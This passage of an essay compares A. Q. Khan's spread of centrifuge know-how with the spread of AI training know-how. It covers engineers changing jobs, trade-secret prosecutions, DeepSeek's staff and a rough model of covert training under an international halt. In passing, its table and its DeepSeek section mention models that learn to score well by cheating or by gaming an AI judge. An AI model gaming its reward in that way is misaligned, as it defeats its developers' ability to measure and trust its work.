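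Kemp favours putting more effort into changing what governments want. In his interview with MIT News, he recommended reducing the threats that make countries feel they need a bomb, and making leaders who seek one less admired at home and abroad. He would keep export controls, which, according to Nextgov, he still considers useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

The best evidence for Kemp's policy is that many countries could build nuclear weapons but have not. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges did not go on to make weapons. Hymans had already asked in 2006 why so few countries had nuclear weapons when so many had the ability. A lack of know-how is evidently not what holds Sweden or Japan back. But it is hard to see what anyone could have offered Pakistan to give up its programme once India had tested a bomb.

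MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted governments to work on skills, materials and motives together. How much each helps depends on the country. Libya could probably have done nothing without foreign specialists, so keeping a few dozen people away might have been enough to stop its programme. Iran now has its own centrifuge builders, so stopping someone like Khan from visiting would make little difference.

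## How AI training know-how has moved, 2023–2026

Most of the know-how for training frontier AI models has moved legally, when people changed jobs or companies published their methods. A few engineers have been accused in court of taking files or secretly recording colleagues, but none of those cases has shown that stolen material improved anyone's model.

### What people who train models know

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first phase of training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The basic methods for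 both phases are public. Laboratories compete on the details, and a single run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

The table sorts this work into explicit and tacit knowledge, but the division is rough because people keep writing down what used to be tacit.

| Part of the work | What people can write down | What they learn mostly by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Sources, filtering programs, proportions of each kind of text | Suspecting that a sensible-looking filter does harm |
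| Architecture and settings | The network's design, learning rates | Finding a good combination without testing them all |
| Scaling up | Formulas that predict large runs from small ones | Knowing which small results will not hold up |
| Running thousands of chips | Monitoring tools, restart programs, fault logs | Diagnosing a fault that nobody has seen before |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithms, tasks, scoring rules | Noticing that a model scores well by cheating |
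| Judging ideas | Records of failed experiments | A sense of which ideas deserve the chips |

Preparing data can surprise even the people doing it, although it looks like the most mechanical job. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, released 15 trillion tokens of web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues report in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) that they expected to improve the collection by removing pages that appeared in more than one of their 96 snapshots of the web, but models trained on the result were no better. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed. They switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot, and anybody can now copy that decision without repeating the experiments.

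Some knowledge about scaling fits in a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and estimated a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs only slightly more compute, and its loss comes out at 1.94. DeepMind built that model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Like Zippe's centrifuge, the lesson took a lot of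 work to find and very little to explain: most laboratories had been making their models too big and training them on too little text.

Written knowledge can also be wrong, as Khan's engineers found with the Dutch design. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed data from the DeepMind team's charts and found that the published constants did not fit the data well. The two losses above are therefore approximate, although the advice to use more text has held up.

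### Keeping the chips running

Knowledge of how to keep the machines running has moved most clearly from tacit to explicit. In 2022 Meta trained a model called OPT on 992 chips and published its engineers' logbook. Zhang, Roller and colleagues report in *OPT* (2022) that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

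Two years later Meta trained a far larger model on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. Meta had built much of its engineers' skill into software, as the manufacturers of PCR machines had built laboratory technicians' skill into the machines.

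Somebody still has to work out the cause of each new fault. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a run on 384 chips that the team abandoned after a trillion tokens, because the new model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team had split the large network across several chips, and each chip was starting from the same random numbers when they should have been different. Like the Iranian technicians' use of bare hands, the mistake takes one sentence to explain, but it wasted a good deal of computing time, and the team could not have learned about it from a general description of how to train a model.

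### The value of failed experiments

Companies publish their successes far more often than their failures. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's account of training a model to reason by reinforcement learning, describes two approaches the company gave up: scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through many possible answers as a chess program does. For most of the training, DeepSeek also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model may learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

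Failed experiments account for much of the cost of research. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the model's final training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and training in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer a lot of money without taking any files.

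Remembering failures also helps people judge new ideas. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that choosing the right problems matters even more than technical skill, and that researchers develop this taste by watching which ideas succeed. This taste seems very similar to the judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi's bomb designers described. But a small AI experiment can produce a result in a day, while a weapons designer might wait a year or more for a test. AI researchers therefore probably need less than the designers' five to ten years to develop good judgement.

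### Changing jobs

People who train models change employers often. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model, and all eight people who wrote it at Google had left the company by 2023. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 67% of OpenAI's recruits and 64% of Meta's were still there after two years. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, kept 80%. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

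*Training great LLMs entirely from ground zero in the wilderness as a startup* (2024) is the best account of what somebody can take along in such a move. Its author, Yi Tay, left Google in 2023 to help found the start-up Reka. He describes missing Google's software and reliable hardware. Some of the chip clusters that Reka rented failed every few hours. The company could afford very few test runs, so Tay and his colleagues changed many settings at once and relied on "gut feeling and instinct". That was enough to produce competitive models within about a year. Tay had good reason to present his instincts favourably, but his list of what he left behind is believable. Khan was missing similar things when he returned to Pakistan, where he lacked a working plant, good tools and colleagues who could run them.

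Employers in California can do little to stop these moves. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, courts in some other states will act if an employee's new job will inevitably lead him to use his old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that argument because it would amount to a ban on working for competitors, which state policy forbids. A company there has to show that somebody actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret improperly.

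### Linwei Ding's files

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

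A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, seven for economic espionage and seven for stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood. Chhabria had earlier found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex.

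On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that had given it seed money, and on three related Chinese entities (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

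Ding seems to have gained little from the documents. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

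Even a better organised thief would have struggled to use some of the material. A description of Google's chips is of limited use to a company that cannot get them made, and Chinese chipmakers lack the best machines, as Liang Mong-song found at SMIC. The software would probably have been more useful, because a company can adapt it to the chips it can buy. Ding also still had his experience from more than four years at Google, which investigators could not have recovered by searching his computer.

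### Xuechen Li and the job interview

Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, accepted an offer from OpenAI in the summer of 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, xAI accused him of stealing trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement, misusing its computers and committing fraud. According to xAI, Li had copied its entire source code to a personal cloud account and admitted the theft. The case, which began over these files, ended in an argument about skills.

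In September 2025, the court issued a temporary order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material. OpenAI then withdrew its offer, so he never started. Li's lawyer had conceded that the court would issue an order but worried about self-incrimination, because Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

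xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight of its engineers and executives had left within a short time, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and it accused two of them of copying files. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again, this time for good, on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

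The presentation is the part most relevant to unwritten knowledge. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin regarded questions about an applicant's past projects as a routine part of hiring. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, any employer who asked them could be liable. Under her ruling, xAI could still pursue Li for the code but could not stop a competitor from interviewing him about what he had learned. Neither the temporary order nor the dismissal decided whether he had taken the code.

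xAI's own success had weakened its case against OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden point out, keeping Li out of OpenAI meant that xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used anything he brought. But even if Li had started work, it would have been hard to prove that his files had influenced a particular model. Inspectors could recognise a modified Dutch centrifuge in Iran from its parts, whereas the weights of a finished model reveal little about the code that trained it.

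Courts can sometimes infer copying from speed. In a 2019 self-driving car case, a company demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left a competitor, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. This argument would be harder to make against a leading AI laboratory, which releases new abilities every few months anyway. A small company that suddenly caught up would look more suspicious, although DeepSeek's example suggests that such suspicion could easily be wrong.

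### A microphone behind the television

In the most recent case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report, prosecutors accuse him of hiding a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive meeting room around 28 September. Officials say he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)).

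Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial starts on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. In the motion for his release, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

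OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. If the accusation is true, the target was knowledge people may not have written down, such as plans or opinions about which research was working. A recording could pass that on without the speakers' help, but a listener could not ask them questions.

### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek is the best test of whether a company needs people who trained abroad. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well on many tests as o1, a similar model from OpenAI. OpenAI had first previewed o1 four months earlier but had not published its method. Like the Soviet bomb team, however, DeepSeek's researchers knew that somebody else had succeeded.

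Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's main technical papers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), they found career information for 201 authors. More than half (111) had never studied or worked outside China. Only 49 had ever been at an American institution, and nearly two thirds of those were there for just a year.

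These numbers are strong evidence that a company can reach or come close to the frontier without a large group of returning engineers, but weaker evidence that returning engineers made no difference. Most of Pakistan's centrifuge staff had never worked for URENCO either, and a survey of them would have made Khan seem insignificant. Two or three of the 49 people with American experience could have been unusually important, and a count of affiliations cannot identify them.

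Foreign knowledge also reached DeepSeek by other routes. Its researchers could read the transformer paper, DeepMind's scaling formula and Meta's long report on Llama 3. They trained V3 on 2,048 chips from the American company Nvidia. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek using distillation, training one model on another's answers. The White House has since accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Like the countries in Kemp's study that built centrifuges after Zippe's report had circulated, DeepSeek did the work itself but started from a large body of other people's published results.

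DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1 along with a description of how it had trained them. It also used about 800,000 of its own models' answers to improve six smaller models from other companies. Anyone can run and modify open-weight models like these, but they come without the training data or records of abandoned experiments, so a company that wants to build the next model must still do much of the work itself.

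### How much comes from ideas and how much from chips

The value of this know-how depends on how much of AI's progress comes from better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range: five to 14 months). At the central rate, a laboratory a year behind on methods would need almost three times as much compute to get the same result. However, the paper attributed 60% to 95% of recent performance gains to larger models and more data, and only the rest to better methods.

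A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), suggests that most of the improvement in methods came from very few ideas. It started from an estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the important innovations one by one on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

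If both studies are right, the most valuable know-how of that decade was in a paper anyone could download, but only organisations with a lot of chips could benefit fully from it. A carrier with good ideas would then be much less useful to a poor employer than to a rich one. But both studies stop in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important, and laboratories have since become more secretive, so unpublished methods may well account for a larger share of progress now.

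The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a secret advantage lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, so the gap depends on the skill. These comparisons exclude anything the closed laboratories have not released. The gap also reflects differences in compute and possibly distillation, so it does not measure how quickly methods alone spread. It is still much shorter than the twenty years Iran took to fill a hall with centrifuges.

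### Research skill in a file

Until recently, tacit skill in training AI models could move only with the people who had it. That is changing because AI systems now do part of the research.

The evidence is strongest for work that a computer can score. In 2024 the evaluation group METR gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of training code run faster. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, *RE-Bench*, 2024). In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%, doing work that skilled engineers would otherwise have done.

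Skilled people no longer have the same advantage on longer tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) finds that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. They are also improving at work that is harder for METR to measure, which is where judgement about promising ideas would show up.

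Anyone who copies the weights of such a model copies this ability too. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Unlike Khan's drawings, a copied model can answer questions about a fault, suggest a cause and write the correction. It needs no salary, stays usable for as long as someone keeps a copy, and can help many users at once if there are enough chips to run it.

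A model is unlikely to have all the knowledge of an engineer from the laboratory that built it. Unless the laboratory trained it on internal records, it will not contain details of last year's failed experiments or which supplier's chips kept breaking. Research also needs far more compute than running one copy of a model, because new ideas have to be tested. But an organisation that would once have had to recruit an experienced engineer to find the fault in a training run can now download much of that skill for free.

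## Khan's case compared with engineers idled by an AI training halt

Suppose the countries that lead in AI agree to stop training more capable models. Existing models stay in service, but several thousand people who know how to build the next ones lose their usual work. A state, or a company under a state's protection, has hidden some chips and continues training in secret. It would want to hire a few of these people, and one of them might bring it know-how, as Khan did for Pakistan.

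No such agreement exists in December 2026, and each pause in 2026 was a single company's decision. In the latest, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. A commenter there notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, so the delay has probably left few people idle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

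In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. He wants an international deal because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

### What the proposals say about researchers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from superintelligent AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's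 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or host such research. The ban would still apply if a company in one country hired someone in another country to operate chips in a third.

American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do this research and track where they work. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to put some experts out of work, and cite ISTC, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for helping them. They also cite the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as an example of controlling researchers "by simply paying them well". Informants and their families would get asylum. In a footnote, Scher and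 colleagues suggest that researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence could be charged with crimes against humanity.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, including searches, lie detectors, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. Jack Clark's newsletter also lists keeping track of important AI researchers as a possible measure.

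AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Lifland and five others, describes nearly the opposite approach. In its "Plan A", governments delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so an engineer would have few secrets left to sell.

### Point by point

| | Khan | An idled AI engineer | In AI, one carrier is |
|---|---|---|---|
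| Scarce physical input | Centrifuge parts and uranium; Pakistan learned to make many of the parts | Advanced chips, which very few countries can make | Less dangerous |
| Ease of copying | Weeks of access, a photocopier and a diplomatic bag | Minutes, for files; copied model weights work at once | More dangerous |
| Team size | A large laboratory, a plant and dozens of suppliers | Perhaps a few hundred key people | More dangerous |
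| How fast knowledge ages | Slowly | Within months in normal times, but slowly during a halt | More dangerous |
| Published substitutes | Zippe's report on a simple machine | Detailed papers and open-weight models | Less dangerous |
| Recipient's own staff | Good physicists, but almost nobody who knew centrifuges | Many trained people in most countries that have the chips | Less dangerous |
| Motives | Patriotism, then money and admiration | Money, frustration, or a belief that the halt is wrong | Slightly more dangerous |
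| Traces | Years of repeated orders for odd parts | Chips and power for a large run, very little for small experiments | More dangerous |

The carrier has the advantage in more rows, but the first row probably outweighs several of the others. Pakistan's engineers took imported inverters apart and learned to copy them. Nobody is likely to copy an advanced AI chip that way within a few years, as China's long effort to copy ASML's machines suggests. DeepSeek had plenty of money and good engineers, but the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the bans on chip shipments were the company's real problem.

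But know-how can replace some of the missing chips. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese laboratories had responded to the shortage with better algorithms and engineering. An engineer who brings a laboratory a more efficient way to train models helps it much as extra chips would.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think only hundreds of them are critical. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. Each recruit would therefore make up a larger share of a secret team than Khan did at Kahuta. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a country able to hide a large data centre probably already has some of them. A country as short of trained people as Libya was would probably lack the chips.

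A halt would most change how quickly an engineer's knowledge loses its value. Zippe's knowledge kept its value for years because the West had not caught up. AI secrets normally lose theirs much faster, because competitors find or publish the same methods. If a halt stops legal research, an engineer's memory of the last unpublished methods might still be worth buying five years later, though the engineer's practical judgement would probably have declined by then.

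In the model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that is behind advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. The second source adds less as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. But if the world's compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the level where the leader stopped, and other countries have less time to respond. Cooperation lasts about 25 months in the version where both sides do matching, verified safety research, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. An engineer who took the leader's methods to another country would make the gap close sooner.

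The evidence on motives is mixed. Very few Soviet scientists went to hostile states despite years of unpaid wages, while the engineers who sold URENCO's secrets lived comfortably and some had grudges. A halt would give thousands of proud people a grudge at once, and some would sincerely believe the halt was a mistake. It would also make it a crime to continue their old work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

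### Is the nuclear comparison any good?

Many people think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and collects the objections. Critics say that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. They also say that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the field, that AI changes quickly, and that governments do not agree about its danger as they did about that of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

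The objection about private companies is weak in Khan's case, since he worked for a private contractor and bought most of what he needed from private firms. The objection about AI's many uses is more serious. A centrifuge engineer in 1975 had few employers to choose from, but someone who can keep 10,000 chips running is useful to any cloud computing company. A halt could not keep such people out of all related work, so they would keep their skills.

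Hatz also reports two objections from Sastry and colleagues, who study how governments could control compute. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no real equivalent of releasing a trained model's weights. The second is probably the biggest difference, because copied weights work at once, while Khan's drawings were useless without a plant. An engineer who took a model's weights would be less like Khan than like the Chinese officials who reportedly sent Pakistan 50 kilograms of HEU, although he could give away the same weights many times and China could give away its uranium only once.

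Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that differences can be instructive too. In one of the works reviewed, Toby Ord examines Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concludes that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would not keep the key ideas of AI secret for long. In another, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips.

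Her review also mentions that a single case is weak evidence, and this applies to Khan's case too. He is famous because he did so much damage, and there are no books about the thousands of people who had access to URENCO's secrets and took nothing.

### The case that engineers would break the halt

Scher and colleagues make the strongest argument that limits on compute would fail without limits on research. If AI methods kept improving about threefold a year, as they have in the past, then after five years a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 243 times as much compute. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

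The research needs little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. On this view, a few dozen engineers across several countries could slowly make a hidden data centre more powerful without adding chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that secret projects become more dangerous the longer the pause lasts.

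The AI Futures Project replies that the hidden data centre would be too small. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A comment on the project's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, sums up the position as "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

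Small clusters are also poor for testing ideas, because many that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. An engineer with eight chips may come up with a dozen promising methods and have no way to tell which would work in a large run.

Critics reply that a small percentage of the world's chips may still be a very large number. The discussion under the follow-up post gives a median of 1.5 million H100s for a secret Chinese project, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects it. One commenter notes that a single H100 may supply about as much computing power as a human brain needs. If so, the project would have enough hardware for more than a million brains and would lack only the right algorithms. The post also reports Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A lets "dry tinder" pile up, meaning legal data centres that a country could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement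 collapsed.

The compute argument looks stronger for the first few years of a halt, because large data centres are hard to hide and rediscovering years of lost progress takes time. It weakens after that. Even Astral Codex Ten concedes that if chips and algorithms keep improving, university equipment will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and no country could then trust another's promise to keep the halt.

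### An estimate of what the recruits are worth

A rough calculation shows how much the engineers might matter. It is only an illustration, and most of the inputs are guesses:

- The halt idles all 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies.
- One in 1,000 joins the secret project, about the rate at which people with access to URENCO's secrets are known to have taken them. That makes five carriers.
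- Each carrier knows a fifth of the laboratories' unpublished methods, and what they know overlaps at random.
- All the unpublished methods together are worth six months of progress, which is in line with the gap of three to seven months between open and closed models.
- The project wants a model that a leading laboratory could train in three months with published methods, but it has one-fortieth as many chips. Without help, it would need ten years.

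If that laboratory had a fifth of the world's AI compute, the hidden share would be 0.5%. The follow-up post to Plan A estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4%, so this is a plausible amount. With n carriers, the training time in years is

T = 10 / 3^(K/2), with K = 1 − 0.8^n

where K is the share of the unpublished methods that the project learns. The 3 is the yearly fall in the compute needed, and dividing K by two reflects the six months.

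| Assumption changed | Carriers | Years until the model is ready | Years the carriers save |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| One in 3,700 joins, as with Soviet scientists | about 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| One in 100 joins | 50 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Secrets are worth two years of progress | 5 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Ten times as many hidden chips | 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A tenth as many hidden chips | 5 | 69 | 31 |
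| The project improves its methods as fast as the whole field did before the halt | 5 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

When the model arrives depends mainly on the number of hidden chips. Ten times as many chips bring it forward by more than six years, while ten times as many recruits bring it forward by about one, because later recruits mostly repeat what earlier ones have told. The first recruit saves a year and the fifth about four months. Whether the halt idles 5,000 people or 50,000 therefore matters little, although stopping the first two or three recruits would delay the model considerably.

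The last row is the most worrying because the project spends almost two years on research and then trains its model in eleven months. AI models might keep up the pace of an entire industry, which five recruits could not. Scher writes that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until AI can do the research itself, and after that only compute. Public models already do part of that research. If a halt comes late enough, the secret project may hardly need the engineers, who save it only four months in the last row.

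The formula probably undervalues how experience helps engineers catch mistakes. A hidden mistake in a seven-year training run could waste years, but an engineer who has seen it before might notice it in the first week.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much time Plan A's openness would save the project. If governments published every method, the project would finish in 5.8 years without recruiting anybody. That is about four years sooner than if the methods stayed secret, but only one year sooner than if five engineers leaked them.

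### Paying people to stay

Paid re-employment has had little measurable effect, since Soviet scientists without Western grants also stayed away from hostile states. If a similar programme cut the number of AI recruits from five to two or three, the secret model in the estimate would arrive about a year later. That delay would be worth paying for, although AI engineers would expect far more than ISTC's roughly $12,000 per participant.

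Money alone would not have kept Stemmler or Schaab, who thought their employer had overlooked their talents, but interesting work and some recognition might have. For engineers idled by a training halt, safety research is the obvious choice, and Anthropic's reassignments suggest that companies can move people into it quickly. The drawback is that engineers who study the safety of large models would stay good at training them. American auditors found a similar problem at Russian institutes, where grants helped to recruit and keep young weapons scientists.

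### Listening to colleagues

Colleagues noticed Khan and the Germans who helped Iraq, but FDO dismissed Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, and the German police soon let their suspects go. Employees therefore need a way to report outside the company, to someone with the power to act. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation.

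Offering informants rewards and asylum would work better against a company than against a state. An engineer inside a guarded government laboratory would have to defect, so asylum for the whole family matters more than the reward. Every extra recruit might still expose the project, and by the estimate the later recruits add little, so a sensible secret project would keep its team small.

Stings might deter both recruits and recruiters. In 1990, Iraq's scientists were wary of an offer made in Khan's name because they feared it was a sting. If idled engineers knew that some job offers came from the police, they would be wary of genuine recruiters too.

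### Watching purchases

Purchases revealed Pakistan's plant and eventually Libya's, but governments lacked the laws or the will to stop Pakistan's and needed informants to stop Libya's.

Chips should be easier to monitor than centrifuge parts because few factories make them. The main gap in monitoring is the chips a country buys before the halt. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% assumes that China starts hiding chips a year before the agreement, while buying them is still legal. But chips usually last only a few years, so a project that needed seven years would have to replace most of them at least once, under much closer supervision. Pakistan had the same difficulty with its P-1 centrifuges.

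Hiring leaves traces too. If only a few hundred people are critical, governments could notice when several of them leave their jobs and cannot explain their income. Governments would be less likely to notice one who stayed at home and gave advice over an encrypted connection.

Purchase records would be of little use against the small experiments that worry Scher. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and a university department could explain buying them as easily as Pakistan explained its first few inverters by saying they were for its textile mills.
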